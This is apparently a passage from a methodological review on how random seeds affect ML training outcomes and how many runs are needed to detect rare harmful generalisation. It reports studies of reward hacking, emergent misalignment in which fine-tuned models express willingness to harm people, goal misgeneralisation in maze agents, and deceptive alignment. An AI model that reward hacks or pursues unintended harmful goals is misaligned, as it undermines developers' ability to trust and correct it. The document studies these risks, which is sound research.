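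Giving two programs the same seed may not pair their runs. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, warns that the programs may use random numbers in a different order, and recommends generating the shared randomness once and replaying it for both. For neural networks, this means saving the starting weights and the data order, though networks of different sizes cannot share starting weights. Even when two methods can share both, Yang and Park's lucky combinations of weights and data order suggest that a good seed for one method may be ordinary for the other.

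This may be why Colas and colleagues treat reinforcement learning runs as unpaired, while *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) strongly recommends pairing. Pairing is worth trying when both methods can use the same random choices, since it adds no training runs. But a plan should include enough runs for an unpaired comparison unless a pilot has shown a clear correlation between paired results.

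### Counting runs instead of test questions

All these calculations treat one run as one observation, however many questions the trained network answers. Krishnamachari gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in a single run and reports a sample size of one million. The packets share one random setup, so together they are one observation of how the system behaves. Counting them separately, which is called pseudoreplication, makes confidence intervals far too narrow.

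Test questions cause the same problem. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion weights to write short programs that transform grids of numbers. They tested it on 500 new tasks that required combining two operations, and counted a task as solved if any of 64 attempts was correct. With one seed per point, the score barely rose between 100 and 200 training examples of such combinations, then climbed to 32.8% at 250. To find out whether this plateau was real, they added two more seeds at every point. The table gives some of the results:

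| Training examples | First seed | Second seed | Third seed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 11.2% | 4.6% | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 20.4% | 20.8% | 4.4% | 15.2% |
| 150 | 21.6% | 25.2% | 25.6% | 24.1% |
| 200 | 21.4% | 30.2% | 26.4% | 26.0% |
| 250 | 32.8% | 35.2% | 32.8% | 33.6% |

The plateau disappeared from the averages. Part of the change comes from the third run at 100 examples, which failed outright. But without that run, the average at 100 examples would be 20.6% and the curve would still rise steadily. The first seed had done worse than the others at 150 and 200 examples.

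Two runs of the same training method with 200 examples scored 21.4% and 30.2%. If we treat the 500 tasks as the sample, that gap is about 3.2 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.001. A test over tasks can therefore correctly show that one network is better than the other, but we would be wrong to conclude from it that one training method is better than another.

Ma and Anand report failures in two of the 12 runs trained on 100 or fewer such examples, and in none of the 12 trained on 150 or more. (A run with 25 examples also scored 4.4%, but they did not count it as a failure because the other runs with 25 examples did little better.) They suggest that 150 or more examples are more reliable. That is plausible, but the failures alone are weak evidence for it. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.48, and the true failure rate with 150 or more examples could still be as high as 22%.

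The paper's main comparison has better support. The average score over seven runs was 16.4% when the prompts contained examples chosen to rule out simpler programs, and 6.9% over another seven runs when they did not. Welch's test on the runs gives a p-value of about 0.004. The paper's headline figure of 18.3% for the better condition leaves out one failed run.

Most of the paper's other confidence intervals treat the 500 tasks as the sample. For example, a further stage of reinforcement learning raised the score by 2.1 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 3.1. That stage was run only once, so the interval shows that one trained model improved, but not how much another run would improve.

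In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) analysed their results both ways. They studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its tests instead of solving the problem. Models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in unrelated situations. To try to prevent this, Jose and Stastny first trained a model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. They then taught it to reward hack in four separate runs and compared these with five runs that skipped the documents.

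Their main chart pools the test samples from all the runs in each condition, and they acknowledge that its error bars can understate the variation between runs. In an appendix, they reduce each run to one misalignment score. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36, so the documents had apparently made misalignment worse.

They used an exact permutation test, which compares the observed difference with the differences under every other way of assigning the scores to the two conditions. Nine scores can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways. The real grouping gave the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/126, or 0.008. They note that this is the smallest p-value possible with so few runs. When they removed one of the three misalignment tests from the score, the p-value rose to 0.016.

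Colas and colleagues advise against permutation tests with fewer than ten runs per method, because theirs produced too many false alarms. But they reshuffled the runs at random. An exact test that uses every possible way of dividing the runs between the two methods, including the observed one, has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% when both methods produce the same distribution of scores.

The smallest possible two-sided p-value from this test rises quickly as the number of runs falls, from 0.029 with four runs per condition to 0.10 with three. Three runs per condition can therefore never give a significant result, even if the scores are far apart. Nine runs were enough to detect a large shift in typical behaviour, but they could easily have missed a rare exception.

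## Can harmful generalisation appear in only a few of many identical runs?

Small agents can generalise harmfully in only a few of many runs that differ only in their seeds. Of 512 maze-solving agents trained this way, just one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The evidence on large language models is much more limited, because researchers usually train between one and five copies per setup. Harmful behaviour sometimes appears in one copy and not in another, so a single run can be misleading, but training only a handful of copies would almost certainly miss a rare exception.

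### Capable, but with the wrong goal

Goal misgeneralisation happens when a trained system stays capable in a new situation but pursues a goal its designers did not intend. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that this can happen even if the designers rewarded the right behaviour throughout training, because the unintended goal only has to lead to good results in the training situations.

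In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often skipping the coin. An agent that merely got stuck would have lost its capability, which is usually less dangerous because an incompetent agent can't do much in pursuit of a bad goal.

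In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, so it had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They report that the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across several seeds.

If two goals fit the training data equally well, which one the network learns could depend on the seed. Shah and colleagues list the random starting weights among the things that determine which solution a network reaches.

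### The same choice, repeated with many seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents to study the choice between the yellow gem and the red line. They first had to simplify the maze, because one run in the original version took about 40 hours on a GPU. Shrinking its picture to the agent's 64 × 64 pixels also made the line vanish about half the time, but the gem only a fifth of the time, so some of the apparent preference for yellow may have come from agents that could not see the line. The new mazes were small, had no dead ends and used pure colours, and a run took 40 minutes.

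The study measured capability and preference separately. Capability was the average number of steps an agent took to reach either object, about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. Preference was the share of mazes in which it reached a particular object first. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so a share of 80% counts as a full preference. Both measures were needed because an agent moving at random would have the same preference score as a capable agent that liked both objects equally.

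The first 100 agents differed only in their seeds, which set the starting weights and the training mazes. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, most capably chose the gem, and several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many of the same agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Two fully capable agents differed in this way: the one from seed 3016 went for the green line, and the one from seed 3472 went for the gem.

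A seed sweep can only find differences that its tests can detect. A researcher who had used only the red line would have concluded that the seed hardly mattered. This is how Langosco and colleagues could correctly report consistent behaviour in a setup where different seeds can produce different goals.

### Why the agents preferred different objects

The agents received each picture as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so on a black background an agent could find the yellow line through either of two channels:

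| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | Visible | Visible |
| Yellow gem | Visible | Visible |
| Red line | Visible | Invisible |
| Green line | Invisible | Visible |

An agent that relies on the green channel cannot detect a red line, so it goes to the gem. If the line is green, the agent can detect both objects and may go to the line. An agent that relies on the red channel cannot detect the green line. Training never favoured one channel over the other, so Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the choice of channel arbitrary.

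To test this explanation, they trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. The original textured backgrounds contain uneven amounts of each colour, which may be why the red and green lines gave such different results. About as many of the new agents preferred a red line as preferred a green one, although many had no strong preference. How strongly an agent preferred green to red explained 56% of the variation in how strongly it preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

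One agent preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape as well as colour. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained another 100 agents to find a red line on a black background. They expected no misgeneralisation, because that line is visible in only one colour channel. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and half the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they cannot explain this result.

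A more recent maze study found a stronger role for shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 298 agents to seek objects of various shapes and colours, with some agents trained in two stages with different goals. On unfamiliar objects, shape usually guided the agents more than colour did. A single ranking of the objects for each agent correctly predicted which of two objects it would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the ranking. The broad patterns rest on many agents, but Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so a surprising preference in one agent could come from its training sequence or from its seed.

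### The agent that preferred the white gem

Ramanauskas and Şimşek noticed a few oddities in their results, so they trained 512 agents to find a white line on a black background. White is visible in all three channels, which gives the agents more ways to solve the same task. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes per pair.

Agent-439, named after its seed, was the only agent that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. With 1,000 mazes, the standard error of a measured preference is at most 1.6 percentage points, so a lucky set of mazes cannot explain a strong preference. This preference would be harmful if the designer wanted the agent to find lines, but desirable if the designer wanted it to find white objects.

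One case in 512 is an observed rate of 0.2%. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.005% to 1.1%, or from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 92.

Even that wide interval is too narrow, because it is calculated as if the researchers had chosen the outcome before looking at the results. They instead searched the finished data, using clustering and outlier-detection tools and sorting the agents on various measures. They list ten unusual agents among the 512. One performed worse than chance when both lines had a single pure colour, and two seemed to ignore the blue channel. Another appeared to prefer cyan to yellow, yellow to purple and purple to cyan, a cycle that they dismiss as almost surely a statistical artefact.

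A search like this will make rare outcomes look more common than they are. Suppose the researchers would have noticed any of 100 kinds of odd behaviour, and each kind occurs in one run in 10,000. On average, about five of the 100 kinds would appear among 512 agents, each nearly always in a single agent. Each of those kinds would then seem to occur in 1 run in 512, almost 20 times the true rate.

The Bonferroni method, a standard correction for multiple tests, divides the permitted 5% error among the 11 pairs of objects. This widens the interval to between 1 in 225,000 and 1.6%. The interval is still too narrow, because an agent could have stood out in several ways on each pair.

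One example is enough to show that such an agent can occur, even though it was found through a search. To estimate the rate, the researchers would need to define the behaviour exactly, including how strong the preference must be, and then count it in agents trained from new seeds. If the rate is 1 in 512, they would need 1,533 new agents for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour again. Training them would take about 1,000 GPU hours in the simplified maze and more than 60,000 in the original.

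### Emergent misalignment with two seeds

Language models can also pick up harmful behaviour that their training examples do not contain. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on a narrow task starts to behave badly on unrelated ones. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) traces the term to Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code in 2025. The model then expressed a willingness to harm people when asked about unrelated topics.

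Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced this in GPT-4o, then tried 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. For each seed, they fine-tuned one copy on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, and another AI model scored every answer from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned. The table shows how much lower the insecure copy scored. Stars mark differences significant at the 5% level.

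| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Six other models | −1.46 to 0.33 | −0.48 to 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | No result |

Two models showed the effect on both seeds, three on one seed and six on neither. The paper's main table shows seven models without the effect because it includes Llama-3.1-8B, which has a result for only one seed.

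A model can have a significant result on one seed and a non-significant result on the other even when the two effects are similar, so the three mixed results don't prove that the seed decides whether a model becomes misaligned. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, narrowly missed significance on its first seed (p = 0.051). If the scores were about equally noisy on both seeds, the reported p-values imply that the gap between seeds was 0.7 standard errors for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, 1.5 for Llama-3.1-70B and 1.8 for Qwen3-30B-Base. None of these gaps would be significant by itself.

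Two seeds also say little about how often a particular model develops the effect. These are the exact 95% intervals:

| Seeds showing the effect | Plausible rate for that model |
|---|---|
| Both | 16% to 100% |
| One | 1.3% to 98.7% |
| Neither | 0% to 84% |

The results for DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B rule out misalignment being a very rare accident in those models, but they don't show that every run would become misaligned. For the six models without the effect, the 12 clean runs together put the average rate of misalignment below about 22%, though one model's rate could be much higher. If only 1% of a model's runs became misaligned, two seeds would have a 2% chance of including a misaligned run.

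In the headline result, 2 of 12 models (17%) showed consistent misalignment. That percentage is the share of models affected, not the probability that a new run of any one of them will be misaligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein also found that misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. They therefore recommend stopping training early, at the last saved version with no significant sign of misalignment. In five of the seven affected runs, this version kept at least 90% of what the model learned about the task.

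However, the right moment to stop can depend on the seed. For DeepSeek-V3.1 it was step 8 on both seeds, but for Qwen3-235B it was step 24 on the first seed and step 12 on the second. A developer who chose step 24 based on the first seed and then retrained with the second would have ended up with a misaligned model. "Safe" here means only that the test found no significant difference, so a small effect could already have been present.

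### Evidence that luck matters less

If chance could easily lead a model to a harmless way of learning the narrow task, some runs should learn the task well and stay aligned. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for such runs. They fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on risky financial advice, varied how the learning rate rose and fell, and searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other.

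With 24 questions about harmful topics, the largest advantage in alignment was 14.4 points out of 100. It fell to 9.1 points with 50 questions, 4.1 with 100 and 1.5 with 320. As with Jordan's image classifiers, much of the apparent difference between runs came from using a small test. With 320 questions, training loss and alignment had a correlation of 0.84, so runs that learned the bad advice more thoroughly tended to be more misaligned.

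This counts against the idea that many runs escape misalignment by luck, but it is only weak evidence against rare escapes. In this experiment, Zhang and colleagues studied one model and one dataset, and changed the learning schedule instead of running a large seed sweep. The correlations and significance levels in their paper imply that they compared about 33 results. Even if each result came from an independent run, escapes could occur in up to 9% of runs and still not appear in any of the 33.

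Their finding also suggests another explanation for the mixed results in the two-seed study. If misalignment grows as a model learns the task, two runs may be heading for the same outcome at slightly different speeds. When training stops after a fixed number of steps, one run could end just before it reaches the threshold for misalignment and the other just after. Testing each run at several points during training would distinguish a delay from a lasting difference.

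The choice of training data can have a larger effect than either explanation describes. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned the same 12 models on reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, although that material overlaps with the test questions. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that emergent misalignment was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

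### Other harmful behaviour in language models

Studies of other behaviour have found that seeds change the size of an effect and occasionally its direction. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small language models on harmless instructions, with five seeds per setup, and measured how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every setup. In the most extreme case, the share of fulfilled requests ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds, though some of that gap probably came from random variation in the models' answers.

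*Why2Speak* (2026) compared two reinforcement learning rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, using three seeds each. It measured how strongly the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. The accuracy reward gave results of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the faithfulness reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. With only one seed per reward, either reward could have appeared better, depending on the seeds used.

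Many studies don't include enough runs to notice such differences. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, fine-tuned on 13 datasets, for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. It found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. But the study used only one seed for each combination of model and dataset, so its confidence intervals leave out variation between runs, and some of these patterns might change on retraining.

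*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeated its experiments with three seeds and reported the mean. The mean doesn't show whether all three models misbehaved equally or one was much worse than the others, and these are very different risks for a developer about to train one model.

### From small agents to large models

The maze agents are tiny, and they differed in how they responded to objects visible in only one colour channel, which are rare in real photographs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also acknowledge that the simplified maze may not have been varied enough for the agents to learn any meaningful generalisation. The rate of 1 in 512 therefore can't be used as an estimate for a large language model, or even for agents trained in the original maze.

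More varied training may also make such failures less likely by removing the ambiguity that allows them. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, their agent became much better at pursuing it. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect shields because monsters were nearly always present during its short training games. In longer test games, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Agents trained on longer games, where they encountered situations without monsters, did not make this mistake.

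But developers can remove only the ambiguities they know about. The yellow line had two possible colour channels, and nobody had planned to test for that. Training a large model leaves far more room for unintended rules, and larger networks do not always learn safer ones. In the insecure-code experiments, consistent misalignment appeared only in models with more than 200 billion weights. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also cite the MultiBERTs, whose measured gender bias varied with the seed, as evidence that retraining can change the behaviour of larger language models.

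AI safety researchers discuss this question under the name "path dependence", which *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* defines as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* treats high and low path dependence as two scenarios. If path dependence is high, different runs can produce very different models. If it is low, a few runs are enough to learn how nearly all the models will behave, but retraining won't get rid of a wrong goal.

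The maze results suggest that, for the same networks, whether runs differ can depend on which behaviour is tested. The first 100 agents behaved almost identically when the line was red and very differently when it was green. A large model could likewise behave the same way in every run on most questions but vary with the seed on a few important ones.

### Why the distribution matters for one final model

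Even a developer who releases only one model needs to know how often the same training would produce a bad one. Tests can't reveal everything about the released model, so the risk that remains after a good test result depends on that frequency.

Suppose a safety test catches 90% of bad models and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. If one run in ten produces a bad model, a model that passes still has a 1.2% chance of being bad. If only one run in 512 does, the chance is about 0.02%. The same test result therefore leaves a risk more than 50 times higher in the first case.

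A rare harmful run also poses a different kind of risk from occasional bad answers. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests has the same average rate of harmful answers as a training setup in which 1% of runs produce a model that always gives them. In the first case, many users will occasionally see a harmful answer. In the second, all users get copies of the same weights, so there is a 99% chance that no user ever will and a 1% chance that every user will. Testing the first model on a few hundred requests would almost certainly reveal the problem, but testing a good model from the second setup would not show what the next run might produce.

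Chang and colleagues found that a new pretraining seed can change which attacks get past a model's safeguards, even with the same data and safety training. If 1% of runs generalise harmfully and a developer trains ten successive models, the chance that at least one does so is nearly 10%.

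## What can be learned when hundreds of full training runs are unaffordable?

Researchers who can't afford hundreds of full training runs can test models that others have already trained with different seeds, train many small models, repeat only the last stage of training, or look for early signs of how a run will turn out. These methods can show that an outcome is possible, and sometimes how it arises, but none of them can measure how often a rare outcome occurs in a large model.

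*Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that comparisons of pretraining methods rarely include repeats with independent seeds. It cites two comparisons, with models of 1 to 8 billion weights, that used one run per method. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), the experiments on 3-billion-weight models alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). That was too many to repeat every setup, so the researchers trained three seeds for one important comparison. The average gain on ordinary tasks was steady, at 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have suggested either harm or benefit.

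### Published sets of repeated runs

Pretraining each of the 25 MultiBERTs took about 1,728 hours of computing on Google's TPU chips, or 43,200 hours in all. Anyone can download the models and run a new test on all of them without paying for pretraining.

Sellam and colleagues used them to study gender bias. They trained a classifier on top of each model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and measured how closely its errors followed the real share of women and men in 60 occupations. Accuracy varied little between pretraining seeds (62.6 ± 1.2%), but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Some of that range came from the classifier training, which they repeated five times per model, but the pretraining seed contributed a large part. A researcher with only one copy of BERT could have found it nearly unbiased or strongly biased, depending on the seed.

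They also tested a remedy by training each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps, 2.5% of the original length, on text with randomly swapped gendered pronouns. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). This design is efficient because only the last stage is new, yet the runs still start from 25 independently trained models.

With 25 models and 60 occupations, both the seeds and the test items are small samples. Sellam and colleagues therefore introduced the Multi-Bootstrap, which redraws the seeds and the test items separately, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the result each time. They applied it to 25 more models trained from scratch on the altered text. The bias correlation of these models was 0.064 lower than that of the models given the short remedy. The p-value for this difference was 0.005 when only the seeds were redrawn, 0.053 when only the occupations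 were redrawn, and 0.132 when both were. The evidence that full retraining lowered the correlation more than the short remedy was therefore much weaker once both sources of variation were included.

*PolyPythias* reports 50 training runs, ten at each of five model sizes, and 48 of them were stable. In the other two, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model (410 million weights), the loss spiked and accuracy dropped sharply.

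The researchers identified these runs in two ways. They compared final accuracy on four tasks among runs of the same model size and looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the mean. They also calculated statistics such as the overall magnitude and spread of the weights at each saved point in training, and used a hidden Markov model to sort the saved points into five states. Stable runs passed through the states in order. The two outliers skipped a state and later returned to an earlier one. They began to deviate long before their test scores fell.

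The two-standard-deviation rule works only for uncommon failures. If three of ten runs failed equally badly and the other seven scored alike, each failed run would lie just 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. Because the method uses ordinary test scores, it would also miss a run that scored normally but had learned an unwanted rule.

*Physics of Language Models* (2025) reported more variation. Eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-weight model, each trained on 100 billion tokens, scored very differently on several benchmarks, even when all the runs saw the data in the same order. Results on general text prediction and one of the benchmarks were relatively stable. How stable pretraining looks therefore depends partly on the test, and some of the benchmark differences may be noise from a limited number of questions.

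Newer suites have larger models but fewer seeds. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models for *DataDecide*, with three seeds for each combination of 25 datasets and 14 sizes. Only the largest models, with 1 billion weights, have three complete runs for each dataset. At the other sizes, the second and third seeds stopped after a quarter of the target computing budget. Delphi, from the open research project Marin, includes larger models. The model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens* lists several seeds at each of Delphi's three largest training budgets, the largest of which produced a model with 25 billion weights.

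All these suites are too small to rule out rare outcomes. If none of the 25 MultiBERTs shows a behaviour, its true rate could still be as high as 11%. Pooling the 75 complete runs in DataDecide would lower the bound to 3.9%, but that bound would apply only to the average rate across 25 datasets. A suite also can't show what would have happened with different training data, unless that data is introduced late, as in the gender-bias remedy.

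### Many runs of a small model

Small models make large sweeps possible. The 270 bracket-matching Transformers and some recurrent networks in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* took about 25 hours of computing in total on a modern GPU. A researcher can measure success rates at several small sizes and extrapolate to a larger one.

A simple way to do this is to assume that the logarithm of the odds of success changes by the same amount each time the model doubles in size:

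ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log₂ N,

where N is the number of weights. Suppose that a researcher trains 100 networks at each of three sizes, and that 5 succeed with 10 million weights, 10 with 20 million and 20 with 40 million. The fitted line predicts a success rate of 77% at 400 million weights, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 33% to 96%. That interval assumes the trend continues unchanged, which it may not.

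Success rates can rise and then fall as networks get deeper. In the bracket task, a network could learn to check that the brackets are properly nested or only that equal numbers open and close. None of the 90 one-layer networks learned the nesting rule. Two-layer networks strongly favoured it, and only 2% leaned towards the counting rule. With three layers, the counting rule was again the most common single result. Someone who had tested only one and two layers would have expected deeper networks to learn the nesting rule more reliably.

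Extrapolation also fails when the small networks are below the minimum capacity for a task. If they all fail, their results can't be used to predict at what size successes begin or how quickly they become common. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* recommends predicting the probability of success separately from the score of a successful run.

Problems can also appear only in larger models. In PolyPythias, none of the 40 runs below 410 million weights was an outlier, compared with two of the ten at that size. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.037, which is weak evidence because nobody had planned the comparison. Hidden Markov models fitted to the 31-, 70- and 160-million-weight runs could still identify the two outliers at 410 million, even though none of those smaller runs was an outlier, but the one fitted to the 14-million-weight runs could not.

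Forecasts of average performance have been far more successful. According to Marin's model card, a forecast registered in advance came within 0.2% of the final loss of the largest Delphi run, using 1/300 of that run's compute. But average loss is a poor guide to unusual generalisation, as Yang and Park's city networks showed.

Comparisons between datasets are harder to forecast than loss. Magnusson and colleagues ranked 25 datasets by the test scores of models with 150 million weights, and checked the ranking against models with 1 billion. The small models' ranking picked the better of two datasets about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that fitted trends across several sizes were no more accurate with the same amount of compute. These were average scores on ordinary benchmarks, and small models would provide much less evidence about a rare outcome.

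Ordinary variation between seeds also changes with model size. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models quickly became more alike early in training, then diverged sharply. Only the larger models slowly became more alike again. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, found that disagreement between models shrinks with model size N in proportion to N^(−γ), with γ between about 0.08 and 0.20. At those rates, models ten times larger would disagree 17 to 37% less. Results from small models probably overstate how much larger ones differ on ordinary text, but these findings don't show whether a particular rare behaviour becomes more or less common with size.

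An extrapolation is more believable if the success rate changes steadily across several model sizes, the target model is only a few times larger than the largest one tested, and a handful of runs at an intermediate size match the prediction.

### Repeating only the last stage

Starting many runs from one partly trained model is cheaper than training each from scratch, but the runs share whatever the parent has already learned. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much variation this removes. They trained small language models that predict text one character at a time, copied them at various points in training, and continued each copy with the remaining data in a different order. They then compared the disagreement between copies with the disagreement between fully independent runs. If b is the amount of shared training and T the total, the share of disagreement lost is roughly

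0.857 × (b/T)^0.445.

| Share of training in common | Disagreement lost |
|---|---|
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 31% |
| 50% | 63% |
| 90% | 82% |

Even a short shared start removes much of the variation. The last row is an extrapolation, because no copies in the experiment separated later than 62.5% of the way through training. Its value is probably too low, because the formula gives a loss of only 86% of the disagreement for copies that share all of their training. Those copies are identical, so they must lose 100%.

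Many researchers fine-tune with LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In the same experiment, LoRA runs that started from the latest copying point disagreed two to four times less than runs that updated all the weights. Resetting part of the parent at random, as in the Qwen2.5 experiments, restores some variation but leaves the other layers unchanged.

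The formula describes average disagreement about the next character. A behaviour determined by fine-tuning could vary almost as much as it would in independent runs, while one already fixed in the parent may not vary at all. Kirouane and Petrocheilos saw a similar contrast in their three Greek-reasoning runs, which used LoRA on a model with 35 billion weights. Accuracy varied by almost eight points, but all three models always reasoned in Greek and wrote explanations of similar length.

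Repeating fine-tuning runs can also be expensive. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos's study, the difference between seeds was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe. They estimated that they would need about 11 seeds per condition to detect their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points.

Without paying for any pretraining, researchers can fine-tune several models from a published suite a few times each, so that their results don't all depend on one pretrained model.

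### Predicting which runs will generalise

Testing a finished network takes little compute, so predicting its behaviour from its internals doesn't save much if a good out-of-distribution test already exists. Prediction is more useful when no such test exists, or when it works early enough in training to stop unpromising runs.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* tried to predict which rule each bracket network had learned by examining it only on ordinary inputs, where the two rules agree. The researchers looked for attention heads that distinguish positions where more brackets have closed than opened from other positions. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head scored above 50% on the test for the nesting rule. Of all the networks that scored above 50%, 68% had such a head.

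The researchers also fitted predictors to 150 of the 270 networks and tested them on the other 120. They measured the predictors' performance with AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen network that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Predictor | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, new settings |
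|---|---|---|
| Special attention head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Given the 0.95, much of the success in the first column could come from knowing which settings favour nesting. In a seed sweep all runs share the same settings, so that information cannot distinguish them. The study's second experiment is a fairer guide because its 79 question-forming networks had identical settings. There the equivalent attention head gave an AUROC of 0.76 and the general statistics 0.72. The networks' internals contained information about how each run had turned out, but not enough to replace a test.

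Rare outcomes are harder to predict. Assuming about half of the 180 bracket networks followed the nesting rule, the check wrongly flagged about 3% of those that didn't. If the check had the same error rates in a setup where only 1% of runs succeed, about four in five of the networks it flagged would be failures.

A sign can also be useful without being part of the mechanism. Forcing all attention heads to attend evenly made networks with one type of bracket-tracking head better at the nesting rule, so those heads had been interfering with it. A sign like this could stop working if the training setup changes, since there is no clear reason for the link.

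Predictors can also miss behaviour that nobody thought to look for. Of the 30 one-layer networks trained without weight decay, 18 had learned neither expected rule. Their answers on the out-of-distribution test depended only on whether the first bracket was an opening one, although this was not the case on ordinary inputs. The researchers discovered this group by comparing the networks' answers on that test.

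Predicting the result early in training would save the most computing, but it has proved difficult. In PolyPythias, the sequence of states in a complete run almost perfectly identified which of the 410-million-weight models would score badly. With partial runs, a reliable prediction needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. Stopping a bad run at that point would save at most 16% of its computing, so even if nearly all runs were bad, the same computing budget would allow only about 19% more runs. In the bracket task, many networks settled on the nesting rule long after they had mastered the training data, so an early check could have stopped runs that would later have succeeded.

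### What one budget can buy

Training a language model takes roughly

C = 6 × N × D

arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. A common rule for spending computing efficiently is to use about 20 tokens per weight, which makes the cost 120 × N². Halving the size of a model therefore pays for four times as many runs.

Suppose a laboratory can afford 1.2 × 10²² operations. It could train one model with 10 billion weights, ten with 3.2 billion or 400 with 500 million:

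| | One large run | Ten medium runs | 400 small runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights per model | 10 billion | 3.2 billion | 500 million |
| Training tokens per run | 200 billion | 63 billion | 10 billion |
| Chance of seeing a 1% outcome | 1% | 9.6% | 98% |
| 95% upper bound if no run shows it | 95% | 26% | 0.75% |
| 95% interval if half the runs show it | – | 19–81% | 45–55% |

If the large run generalises, the laboratory can claim that a 10-billion-weight model can learn the rule, and it has a model that has learned it. A failed run provides almost no information about whether the next one would generalise.

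Ten medium runs can show whether an outcome is common. They could also be used to compare two methods, with five runs each, but Fisher's test would detect only a very large difference, such as four successes against none or five against one.

Only the 400 small runs can measure a low rate. If four of them succeed, the 95% interval is about 0.3% to 2.5%. Splitting them between two methods would give about a 75% chance of telling a 10% success rate from a 20% one. But these figures apply only to models with 500 million weights. If the rule requires a larger network, all 400 runs will fail, and the resulting 95% upper bound of 0.75% on the success rate will not apply to the 10-billion-weight model.

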